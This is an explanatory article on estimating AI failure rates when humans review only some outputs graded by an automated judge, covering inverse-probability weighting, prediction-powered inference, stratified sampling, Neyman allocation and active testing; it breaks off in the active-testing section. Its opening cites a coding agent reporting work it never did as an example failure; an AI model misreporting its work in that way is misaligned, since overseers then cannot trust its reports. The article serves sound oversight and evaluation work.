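# Choosing which AI outputs humans review, and how the choice affects failure-rate estimates

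## Why a failure rate depends on which outputs are reviewed

Companies that build or deploy large language models want to know how often those models fail, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a coding agent reports work it never did. A person who reads the output can often tell. But a deployed model produces far more outputs than any team can read, so developers leave most of the grading to an automated judge, a model or program that grades another model's outputs. The judge costs much less than human reviewers, but it makes mistakes. The reviewers see only the outputs that some rule selects, which might be a random draw, a cut-off on the judge's score, or an alarm from a monitoring system. Sending an output to a person instead of accepting the judge's verdict is called escalation.

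The pool is the full set of outputs whose failure rate the developer wants to know. A human label is one reviewer's verdict on one output, and the review budget is the number of labels the developer can buy. The failure rate is the share of the pool that human reviewers would call failures if they reviewed all of it. Reviewers never see the whole pool, so the rate has to be estimated from the outputs they label, and the estimate depends heavily on how those outputs were selected.

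### One pool, four failure rates

Suppose the judge flags 800 outputs as failures in a pool of 10,000, and 320 of the 800 actually are failures. It passes the other 9,200, but 184 of those are also failures. The pool therefore contains 504 failures, a true rate of 5.04%.

This judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, is 320 out of 800, or 40%. Its recall (also called sensitivity), the share of true failures that it flags, is 320 out of 504, or about 63%.

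A developer who trusts the judge completely will report its raw rate, 8%. That is too high because the judge's 480 false alarms outnumber its 184 misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with fixed error rates overestimates how often something occurs when it is rare and underestimates it when it is common. For the judge in the example, the switch happens at a true failure rate of about 12%. Well below that rate, false alarms make up most of the judge's count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes daily measurements of this kind at Pinterest, gives the example of a violation that affects 0.1% of content. A grader that wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent items will then find about as many false violations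 as real ones.

Suppose the developer buys 400 human labels and spends 200 on flagged outputs and 200 on passed ones, drawn at random within each group. On average, the reviewers find 80 failures among the flagged outputs and 4 among the passed ones. That is 84 failures in 400 reviews, or 21%, about four times the true rate. Another team reviews only the outputs the judge flagged and divides the number of confirmed failures by the size of the whole pool, which gives 3.2%. Both estimates are wrong even if every human label is correct.

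### Weighting each review by its chance of happening

The 21% estimate is too high because flagged outputs make up 8% of the pool but half of the reviews. This is easy to correct using each output's inclusion probability, which is the chance, known in advance, that it goes to a human. A flagged output had a 200 in 800 chance, or one in 4, so each one reviewed represents 4 outputs in the pool. A passed output had a 200 in 9,200 chance, or one in 46, so each one reviewed represents 46. Reviewers found 80 failures among the flagged outputs and 4 among the passed ones, which represent (80 × 4) + (4 × 46) = 504 failures in the pool of 10,000. The corrected estimate is 5.04% on average.

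The survey statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general version in 1952. Write $y_i = 1$ if a reviewer calls output $i$ a failure and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ for its inclusion probability, $N$ for the size of the pool and $R$ for the set of reviewed outputs. The Horvitz–Thompson, or inverse-probability, estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in R} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

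The weighting works because an output with inclusion probability $\pi_i$ appears in the sample a fraction $\pi_i$ of the time and counts $1/\pi_i$ times when it does, so over many repetitions it contributes exactly $y_i$ on average. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, because the judge only helped decide which outputs people read.

An estimate from a single sample can be far from its average over repeated sampling, so we need to consider both its bias and its variance. Bias is the gap between that average and the true value. Variance measures how much the estimate varies around the average from one sample to the next, and its square root is the standard error. Mean squared error (MSE) is the variance plus the squared bias. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses MSE to compare ways of allocating human labels, with the average that full human annotation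 would give as the target. The table shows the bias, standard error and square root of the MSE for the example, in percentage points.

| Reviews and arithmetic | Failures found | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn from the whole pool | 20 | 5.04% | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 200 flagged and 200 passed, unweighted | 84 | 21.0% | +15.96 | 1.58 | 16.0 |
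| 200 flagged and 200 passed, weighted | 84 | 5.04% | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 100 flagged and 300 passed, weighted | 46 | 5.04% | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 400 flagged, passed outputs assumed good | 160 | 3.2% | −1.84 | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| No reviews, judge's raw rate | 0 | 8.0% | +2.96 | 0 | 2.96 |

The fifth row is the most worrying. Its standard error is by far the smallest of any design that uses human labels, so a developer who computed a confidence interval in the usual way would publish a range of roughly 2.9% to 3.5%, which is far from the true failure rate.

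### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

The table also shows two different jobs competing for the same 400 labels. If the aim is to find failures, to fix them or to train against them, all the labels should go to flagged outputs, where two reviews in five turn one up. If the aim is to measure the rate, most of them should go to passed outputs. About 93% of the variance in the 200-and-200 design comes from the passed group, because one failure more or less there moves the estimate by 0.46 points. Moving 100 labels across to the passed group improves the estimate and cuts the number of failures found nearly in half. (The best split across such groups has its own theory.)

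*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the same separation for prompts that a model answers differently each time. Running every prompt a few times shows roughly how often failures occur overall, but not which of the prompts that have not yet failed would fail on a fiftieth run. The paper's method therefore ranks those prompts by predicted risk and uses the remaining runs on the highest-ranked ones. This is a sensible way to find hidden failures, but the share of runs that fail among the highest-ranked prompts does not estimate the overall share, and it should be higher if the ranking works.

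Published safety results based on hard test sets have the same problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a new version of GPT-5 scored 91% compliant with the company's desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to draw out bad responses, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of such conversations go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

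Social media companies faced the same problem earlier when reviewing posts. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained, but added that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The percentage could be just as high if the systems missed nearly all hate speech. The company therefore used prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks the rules, as its main measure. Meta's *Precision* page describes how the company also samples content it acted on to estimate precision, the share of that content that really broke the rules. This sample can't be used to estimate recall, the share of all rule-breaking content that the company caught.

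Inverse-probability weighting lets one sample help both to find violations and to estimate their rate, but favoring risky items too strongly makes the estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues measured this effect in a system where an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. An exponent on the score controls how strongly the sampling favors risky items. They simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. With the risk score switched off, violations made up 0.5% of the sample. With the exponent at 1, they made up 1.9%, and the spread of the estimates narrowed by about 46%. With the exponent at 4, they made up 20%, but the spread was 2.9 times wider than at 1 because a few sampled items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

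### Correcting the judge instead of ignoring it

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator throws away the judge's verdicts on the outputs that nobody reviewed, which in the example is 9,600 of them. Another approach starts from those verdicts and uses the human labels to measure how far off they are. With $s_i$ for the judge's score on output $i$ (1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, or anything in between), the estimate is the judge's average over the pool plus a weighted average of human label minus judge score on the reviewed items:

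$$\hat\theta_{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in R}\frac{y_i - s_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, the first term is 8%. About 120 of the 200 reviewed flagged outputs are false alarms. Each counts as −1 with a weight of 4, for a total of −480. The 4 failures among the passed outputs each count as +1 with a weight of 46, for a total of +184. The sum is −296 outputs, or −2.96 percentage points, which lowers the 8% to 5.04%.

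Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea into a general method with confidence intervals in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and the method is usually called by that name. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the weighted form from the statistics of missing data, where it is called a "doubly robust" estimator because it stays valid if either the prediction model or the inclusion probabilities are correct. The developer sets the inclusion probabilities and therefore knows them, so the estimator stays valid however inaccurate the LLM judge is.

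A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. In the 200-and-200 design, the correction has no effect because the judge's verdict is the same for every output within a group, so the grouping has already used all the information in it. If the 400 reviews are instead drawn at random from the whole pool, human labels alone give a standard error of 1.07 points. The full correction raises it to 1.25 points because the judge disagrees with the reviewers on 664 outputs, which is more than the 504 failures being counted.

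The usual remedy is to give the judge's scores less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies every judge score in the correction by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses human labels alone, $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, and the estimate stays unbiased for any value fixed beforehand. The best value in the example is about 0.38, which reduces the standard error to 0.95 points. In practice the developer doesn't know the best value and has to fit it to the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues proved in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that with few labels this fitting can make the estimate worse. If the data follow a bell curve, the fitted correction beats human labels alone only when the correlation between judge and human exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102. Failure labels are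 zeros and ones and do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Kim gives a formula for how many human labels a judge can save when every output has the same chance of review. A study that would need 200 human labels without a judge needs only 65 if a judge also scores 2,000 outputs and accounts for 70% of the variation in human ratings. As the judge scores more outputs, the number of labels needed falls toward the original number times the share of variation that the judge leaves unexplained. The judge in the example explains about 22% of the variation, so by Kim's formula it could never save more than about a fifth of the labels. Judges of rare failures will often explain similarly little, since a modest number of false alarms is enough to greatly weaken their correlation with human ratings.

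The correction also needs the reviewed outputs to come from the right place. Lee and colleagues point out that it assumes the same average gap between human and judge in the reviewed set as in the pool. Random selection from the pool with known chances, plus the weights, takes care of that. A labeled set left over from some earlier project does not, and in their simulations the correction came out biased whenever the share of correct answers in the labeled set differed from the share in the data under test. (Methods that work from the judge's known error rates avoid this assumption and make a different one.)

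### Outputs that nobody could have reviewed

Both estimators divide by $\pi_i$, which breaks down if some outputs have no chance of review at all. In practice the developer leaves those outputs out of the second sum and lets the judge's score stand. The bias is then exactly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\pi_i = 0}(s_i - y_i),$$

the judge's net error on the outputs that no human could have seen. In the flags-only design this comes to −184 out of 10,000, the missing 1.84 points.

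Reviewing more flagged outputs does not correct the estimate. A second pool could have the same 800 flags and the same 320 failures among them, but 1,840 failures among the passed outputs instead of 184. Its true failure rate would be 21.6%. A team that reads only flags would see identical data from both pools and report 3.2% for each. It could conclude that it has the first pool only by trusting the judge's passes, and its reviews provide no evidence that those passes are reliable.

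A very small chance of review produces large weights, which make the estimate vary widely. Unlike the error from a zero chance, this variation can show up in the confidence interval if the sample is big enough. The Pinterest system therefore adds a small constant to every item's risk score so that no item's chance is zero, and it never uses the score as a label. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the risk score in simulation, the spread of the estimates grew by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

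A sampling method can unintentionally give some outputs no chance of review. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube samples videos for human review using a formula based on past violation rates at each classifier score. If the historical sample contains no violations in a band of low scores, a naive version of the formula sets that band's rate to zero and never samples from it again, so later reviews can't correct the estimate if it is wrong. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample from the original distribution of videos, without applying the formula. A share of 10% guarantees that no video's weight in the estimate exceeds ten.

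Backlogs can also distort the estimate. As Liu notes, moderators who want to take bad videos down quickly will review the highest-scoring ones first. If they don't finish before the estimate is due, the unreviewed videos are mostly low-scoring, and the planned inclusion probabilities no longer match the actual ones.

### When the reviews find no failures

Low failure rates are hard to estimate even with perfect random sampling. By Liu's rule of thumb, an estimate within 20% of the truth takes about 100 confirmed violations. At the example's rate of 5.04%, that means roughly 2,000 random reviews. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. Measuring that rate with the same precision would take about 200,000 reviews, and measuring how well the model answered those messages would be a further task.

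With smaller budgets, reviewers are likely to find no failures, and the resulting estimate of zero is rarely believable. The rule of three gives a better answer, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/n$ after $n$ random reviews with no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ random reviews is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication, for any series longer than about 30. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models.

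Suppose the judge in the example were much better, and only 18 of its 9,200 passed outputs were failures. A random sample of 200 passed outputs would then contain no failures about two times in three. In those cases, the weighted estimate of missed failures would be zero, but the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 138 of the passed outputs. This bound applies only to the group that was sampled, so finding no failures in 200 reviews of another group, even a more suspicious one, would not limit how many failures the judge could have passed.

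### Human labels have errors too

These calculations treat the human label as correct, but people disagree. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's responses in conversations about mental health, OpenAI found that they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled prompts from an existing safety dataset and changed the harmful-or-harmless label on 27.5% of them. Those prompts were borderline by design, since they came from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier, and the figure for ordinary prompts is presumably lower. But many escalation rules also send borderline cases to people, so a rule that selects the cases hardest for the judge may also select those hardest for the reviewers.

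Weighting magnifies these errors. If reviewers in the example wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as failures, they add about 95 false failures to the estimate and raise it from 5.04% to about 6%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the passed group, where each error counts 46 times.

Having several people read each output improves the labels. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers beat a single reviewer by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in another on F1, which combines precision and recall. But this requires three labels per output, so 400 labels would cover 133 outputs.

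## Stratified sampling by judge score

Splitting a review budget between flagged and passed outputs is a simple case of stratified sampling. The reviewing team divides the pool into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each one. Judge scores are a convenient way to define strata because every output already has one, but other signals also work, such as how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The team then decides how many outputs to label in each stratum and whether to use the scores again to correct the estimate.

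Liu and colleagues tested these decisions on four fully human-labeled datasets. In each run they hid the labels, revealed only those that a procedure selected, and compared the procedure's estimate with the average of all the labels. Three of the datasets record which of two chatbot responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, acted as judges. The study also used the Arena data to estimate a difference between two groups of comparisons, which makes eight preference tests in all. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Human raters decided whether each answer's cited source supports it, and AutoAIS, an automatic scorer, estimated the same thing.

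Only AttributedQA measures something like a failure rate, the share of answers without support. Even the best of the 19 systems fails on 28.6% of the questions, so the study doesn't test how these designs behave when failures are rare.

### What stratifying saves

The basic design takes three steps. Sort the outputs by judge score, cut the list into ten bins of equal size, and spread the labels across the bins in proportion to their size. (Where a dataset has natural groups, such as the four task categories in HelpSteer3, each group gets its own ten bins.) In the main tests the budget was a quarter of the pool. If bin $h$ holds $N_h$ of the $N$ outputs, and the human labels in its sample average $\bar y_h$, the estimate is

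$$\hat\theta_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad W_h = \frac{N_h}{N}.$$

The stratified estimator is the inverse-probability estimator with the same inclusion probability for every output in a bin, so it stays unbiased even if the judge scores outputs poorly.

The design lowered MSE by 7% to 38% on the eight preference tests, compared with drawing the same number of labels without score bins. The gains were larger on AttributedQA, where stratifying cut MSE by 32% to 66% with only 50 labels per system. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the outputs, so it came from the information in the scores and not from dividing the pool.

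The reason is that the variance of the human labels has two parts, the variation within bins and the differences between bin averages:

$$S^2 \approx \sum_h W_h S_h^2 \;+\; \sum_h W_h(\bar Y_h - \theta)^2.$$

Here $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the human labels in bin $h$, $\bar Y_h$ is their average, and $\theta$ is the average for the whole pool. A simple random sample can by chance contain too many outputs from a bin where failures are common, so both parts add to its error. Stratified sampling fixes the number of outputs from each bin, and with proportional quotas the second part drops out.

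A badly calibrated judge can therefore still be useful. Adding 20 points to every score, for example, would not change which outputs fall in each bin. The gain in precision depends only on how much the failure rate differs between bins. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 40% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the passed ones were failures, and that difference accounts for about 22% of the variance. Reviewing 32 flagged and 368 passed outputs, in proportion to their numbers, gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1.07 for 400 outputs chosen at random.

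Stratifying can also make an estimate worse if the quotas ignore the size of the bins. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.5 answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using the answer key in place of human reviewers. They grouped the answers into equal-width bins by the model's stated confidence, so a few bins held most of the answers. With 200 labels, the root MSE was 2.46 points with proportional quotas and 4.56 points with equal quotas. A simple random sample would give roughly 2.8 points. Equal quotas did worse because they put many of the labels in small bins that hardly affect the total.

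### Correcting the estimate as well

A team that has stratified by judge score can still apply the kind of correction that prediction-powered inference uses. Suppose the reviewed outputs in a bin happen to have slightly higher scores than the bin as a whole. If higher scores go with higher human labels, the sample average is probably a little too high as well, and the team can adjust it:

$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_h W_h\left\{\bar y_h + b_h\left(\bar s_h^{\text{ bin}} - \bar s_h^{\text{ sample}}\right)\right\}.$$

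The coefficient $b_h$ plays the part that $\lambda$ played earlier, but each bin can have its own.

To find the most this could help, Liu and colleagues calculated the best fixed coefficient for each bin using all the human labels, which no real team would have. Even then, MSE was only 1.00% to 5.27% lower than with stratification alone. Within a bin, the best linear correction reduces variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between scores and human labels, so these reductions correspond to typical correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.23. A judge's scores may correlate well with human labels across the whole pool, but the outputs in one bin all have similar scores, so the scores provide little information about how those outputs differ.

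Stratification and a fitted linear correction mostly use the same information. Without score bins, the correction lowered MSE by 5% to 38% on the preference tests, almost exactly the same range as stratifying alone. The overlap is complete in the two-group example, where proportional stratification and the best possible correction of a simple random sample both give a standard error of 0.95 points.

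Noise from fitting the coefficients to real labels can easily outweigh a gain this small. A cautious version, which shares one coefficient across the bins of a group and penalizes large values, changed MSE by −2.5% to +0.5%. Fitting a separate coefficient in every bin raised MSE by 3% to 9% on the preference tests. When the budget shrank to 5% of the pool, separate coefficients raised MSE by 30% or more, and in the worst case doubled it.

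Too many bins can make the estimate worse even without a correction. Ten bins in each of HelpSteer3's four groups make 40 strata, and with 100 labels, 30 of those strata get only two labels each. Five bins per group did slightly better in that setting. Liu and colleagues recommend using five to ten bins, fewer when the labeling budget is small, and starting with proportional quotas and no correction. On most of the AttributedQA systems, this design also beat active statistical inference, which gives each output its own probability of review.

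*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) introduced StratPPI, which combines score bins, a separate correction in each bin and unequal quotas. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings with StratPPI gave a confidence interval about as narrow as 600 ratings without it. But the paper compared StratPPI only with unstratified human labels and an unstratified correction. Without a comparison to the stratified human mean, the benefit of the bins can't be separated from the benefit of the correction. The later experiments described above suggest that much of the benefit came from the bins.

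### Neyman allocation

Proportional quotas sample every bin at the same rate, but some bins need more labels than others. A few labels are enough to estimate the failure rate of a bin where nearly all the outputs are fine, but a small sample can be far off if half of them are failures. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best way to divide labels among bins.

With $n_h$ labels in bin $h$, the variance of the stratified mean is

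$$V = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h},$$

apart from a term that doesn't depend on how the team divides the labels. One more label in bin $h$ reduces $V$ by about $W_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h^2$. If this gain is larger in one bin than in another, moving a label from the second bin to the first lowers the variance. No such move helps once the gain is the same everywhere, which means that $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h S_h$. For a total of $n$ labels,

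$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}.$$

Each bin's quota is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the bin's failure rate. It is largest when half the outputs fail and zero when all pass or all fail.

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.49 among flagged outputs and 0.14 among passed ones. Dividing 400 labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation gives 93 reviews of flagged outputs and 307 of passed ones. Flagged outputs get almost three times the number they would get based on group size alone, and the standard error falls from 0.95 to 0.82 percentage points.

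Substituting the best quotas into the formula shows that they lower the variance of the estimate, compared with proportional quotas, by the weighted variance of the $S_h$ across bins divided by $n$. The gain is therefore small when the bins have similar standard deviations. They often do when failures are common, because $S_h$ stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for failure rates from 20% to 80%. Liu and colleagues calculated that perfect quotas would have reduced MSE by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Arena, and by 8% and 11% with the two judges on HelpSteer3. On AttributedQA, where the lowest-scoring bins of some systems contained almost no supported answers, the possible reduction ranged from 8% to 69%. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, perfect quotas lowered the root MSE only from 2.46 to 2.41 points.

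The gains are also modest when a team corrects each estimate with judge scores and collects more labels in groups where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim compared this approach with a single review rate for two groups of outputs. When the judge explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, unequal review rates saved up to 12.9% of the labels. When it explained 60% and 30%, the saving was only about 2%.

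The best sampling rates differ more between bins when failures are rare. At low failure rates, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate, so the best sampling rate for a bin with 4% failures is about 20 times that for a bin with 0.01%. The possible gain is then much larger, but so is the harm if the team is wrong about which bins are nearly free of failures.

### Replacing the unknown deviation with judge confidence

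Neyman's formula needs the standard deviation of the human labels in each bin, which the team doesn't know before collecting them. Fisch and colleagues proposed estimating it from the judge's confidence. If the judge's scores are probabilities with average $\bar s_h$ in a bin, the estimated standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is $\sqrt{\bar s_h(1-\bar s_h)}$. Bins with average scores near one half therefore get larger quotas than bins of the same size with averages near 0 or 1. The estimate of the failure rate remains unbiased if the team fixes the quotas before seeing any labels, but its variance depends on how well calibrated the judge's confidence is. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where the judge's confidence was poorly calibrated, Fisch and colleagues described their rule as "overly aggressive" at larger sample sizes.

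Liu and colleagues kept the bins, the budget and the stratified mean the same and changed only the quotas. Confidence-based quotas gave a lower MSE than proportional quotas for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The effect on MSE ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase for those 19 systems, and from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase on the preference tests.

RTR-2, the system with the largest gain, had five low-scoring bins in which every human label was the same. The judge's scores correctly indicated that these bins needed few labels, so the rule allocated more labels to bins where the human labels varied.

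The same rule failed badly for the Post + rerank system. AutoAIS gave almost every answer in the highest-scoring bin a score close to 1, which implies hardly any variation, but human raters found support for only 77% of those answers. The rule therefore cut the bin's quota from 25 labels to 5, although its true standard deviation, 0.42, was close to the maximum of 0.5. Because each bin holds 100 answers, the cut multiplied that bin's contribution to the estimate's variance by more than six. With 100 labels for the whole system, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

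This is the most dangerous kind of mistake for a team looking for failures. Nearly a quarter of the answers in that bin were failures that the judge scored as almost certainly fine, so the rule sent fewer of the bin's answers to people. The table shows a similar mistake in the two-group example. In the last row, the judge's scores imply a failure rate of 0.01% for passed outputs when the true rate is 2%.

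| How the 400 labels are split | Flagged | Passed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | about 32 | about 368 | 1.07 |
| In proportion to group size | 32 | 368 | 0.95 |
| Equally | 200 | 200 | 0.93 |
| Neyman, with the true failure rates | 93 | 307 | 0.82 |
| Neyman, with overconfident scores for passed outputs | 324 | 76 | 1.48 |

The overconfident scores make the estimate worse than if the team had ignored the judge. In about one sample in five, the 76 passed outputs would contain no failures, and the estimate would miss more than a third of the failures in the pool with no sign of a problem.

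Liu and colleagues also changed the judge's confidence directly. Making the probabilities more extreme, so that 0.8 became about 0.94, increased MSE in 26 of 27 tests. Making them less extreme, so that 0.8 became about 0.67, reduced MSE in 20 of the 27 and moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25. In one preference test, MSE improved even though the less extreme scores matched the human averages less well, so part of the benefit may come from the quotas being closer to proportional. A team with no historical labels to check the judge's confidence against could reasonably make the probabilities less extreme before using them.

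### Learning the quotas from a pilot

A team can use a first batch of human labels, the pilot, to decide how to divide the rest among the bins, instead of trusting the judge. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the labels for a proportional pilot. They then gave more of the remaining labels to bins where the gap between human label and judge score varied more.

Pooling all the labels in each bin and taking their average introduces bias. Suppose 10% of the outputs in a large bin are failures and the pilot samples ten of them. About 35% of the time the pilot finds no failures, so the bin looks uniform and the rule adds only 5 more labels. Otherwise the rule adds 50. The pilot therefore supplies 10 of the 15 labels when it finds no failures, but only 10 of 60 when it finds some, so low pilot results pull the estimate down more than high ones pull it up. The pooled estimate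 averages 8.3% instead of 10%, even though every draw was random.

On AttributedQA this bias reached 1.83 percentage points. It also lowered coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals contained it in only 75% to 91% of runs, depending on the system. Errors in the estimated interval widths also contributed to the shortfall. Using the correct widths raised coverage to between 87% and 95%, and removing the bias as well brought it to about 95% for every system.

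One unbiased alternative counts the pilot labels only for the outputs they belong to and estimates the rest of the bin from the second batch. If the pilot has $m_h$ labels with average $\bar y_{1h}$, and the second batch has average $\bar y_{2h}$, the estimate for the bin is

$$\frac{m_h\,\bar y_{1h} + (N_h - m_h)\,\bar y_{2h}}{N_h}.$$

The second batch is a random sample of the remaining outputs whatever the pilot found, so the estimate is correct on average. Choi and colleagues derive the same estimator. It is inefficient because the pilot uses a fifth of the labels but represents only a twentieth of the pool. Even with proportional quotas throughout, MSE was 19% higher than when all the labels were collected at once. With learned quotas, this estimator did worse than the plain one-stage design for all 19 AttributedQA systems.

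Another option, which Liu and colleagues adapted from work on two-stage experiments, takes a weighted average of this estimate and the pilot's own average, with weights that the review team sets before it sees any outcomes. It is also unbiased, and it avoids the 19% penalty when the quotas stay proportional. With learned quotas, it beat the one-stage design for only one system. Its intervals still covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimate was unbiased, but only because a few very large values offset many small ones. In a typical run, it was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, so the interval was too narrow.

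Despite its bias, pooling had a lower MSE than the one-stage design for 14 of the 19 systems. Its MSE was lower still for all 19 when judge confidence alone set the quotas for the second batch. Those quotas don't depend on the pilot's outcomes, so pooling is then unbiased, and coverage stayed between 93.8% and 95.1%. Pooling with these quotas beat plain proportional sampling for 17 systems, compared with 13 when judge confidence set the quotas for the whole budget. The proportional pilot probably helped by guaranteeing some labels in bins that the judge wrongly scored as safe.

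Averaging the learned quotas with the confidence-based ones gave the best results on AttributedQA. MSE fell for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4% from the confidence-based version. But coverage dropped again, to between 88% and 94%, and the same mixture helped in only one of the eight preference tests. The case for running a pilot is therefore weak unless a team has evidence from similar data that it will help.

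Theory on experiments with two treatment groups supports this caution. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that Neyman quotas from a small pilot can give higher variance than an equal split when the groups vary by similar amounts or when extreme outcomes are rare but large. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proved that the worst-case error is unbounded for any finite pilot, because the pilot can underestimate a group's standard deviation so badly that the group gets almost no further observations.

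Rare failures make such an underestimate likely. If 1% of the outputs in a bin are failures, a pilot of 20 will find none about 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and Neyman's formula, applied as written, would assign the bin no more labels. Liu and colleagues avoided this by returning to proportional quotas for all bins whenever any bin's estimate was zero. Choi and colleagues added half a success and half a failure to each bin's pilot results before calculating the standard deviation, which kept it above zero.

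### Choosing the best system

Developers often want failure rates to choose between models, and a sampling design that estimates most of those rates more accurately can still lead to the wrong choice more often. Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 AttributedQA systems with 250 labels for each. Confidence-based quotas gave a lower MSE than proportional quotas for 13 of the systems, but identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, while proportional quotas did so in 99.1%. With 100 labels per system, the gap widened to 85.8% against 89.9%.

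The best system happened to be one of those that the confidence-based quotas harmed. Its MSE rose by 51%, and no improvement among the weaker systems could make up for that when the task was to find the winner. The choice depends on the error in the difference between two estimates:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j - \hat\theta_k) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_k) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_j, \hat\theta_k).$$

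The covariance matters because reviewers can label different systems' answers to the same questions. If a sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, all the systems look worse, and much of the error cancels when the team compares them. When quotas differ between systems, the systems share fewer questions. Averaged over all pairs of systems, the loss of covariance explained about 80% of the increase in the variance of the differences. When the team drew questions independently for each system, confidence-based quotas ranked pairs of systems slightly better on average than proportional quotas, but they still identified the best system less often, in 96.0% of runs compared with 98.0%.

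## Active testing of language models

Active testing gives each output its own chance of review, which can change as labels come in, whereas stratified sampling gives every output in a bin the same chance. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) sets out the approach for image classifiers and small regression problems. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models.

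The method uses a surrogate, a second model that predicts which label a reviewer would give each item. A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is, and comparing the surrogate's prediction with the tested model's answer gives a predicted loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its average over the pool is the failure rate, and the predicted loss is the surrogate's probability that the output is a failure. The developer draws one output at random, with probability proportional to its predicted loss, and sends it to a reviewer. The developer can update the surrogate with the new label before the next draw, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

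An ideal case shows why it makes sense to favor high losses. Suppose the chance of drawing output $i$ were exactly proportional to its true loss, so that $q_i = \ell_i / \sum_j \ell_j$. Dividing the observed loss by $N q_i$ then gives

$$\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j,$$

which is the average loss of the whole pool, whichever output comes up. A single label would be enough. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier by letting the sampling rule use the hidden labels. No real developer can do that, so the surrogate's predictions have to stand in for the true losses.

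### Why a plain average is biased

Suppose the surrogate gives each of the 800 flagged outputs in the earlier pool of 10,000 a 40% chance of failing and each of the 9,200 passed ones a 2% chance, and that these are the true failure rates of the two groups. On the first draw, each flagged output is 20 times as likely to be chosen as each passed one. After 400 draws, the reviewers will have read about 240 flagged outputs and 160 passed ones, and found about 99 failures. The plain average is nearly 25%, about five times the true rate of 5.04%.

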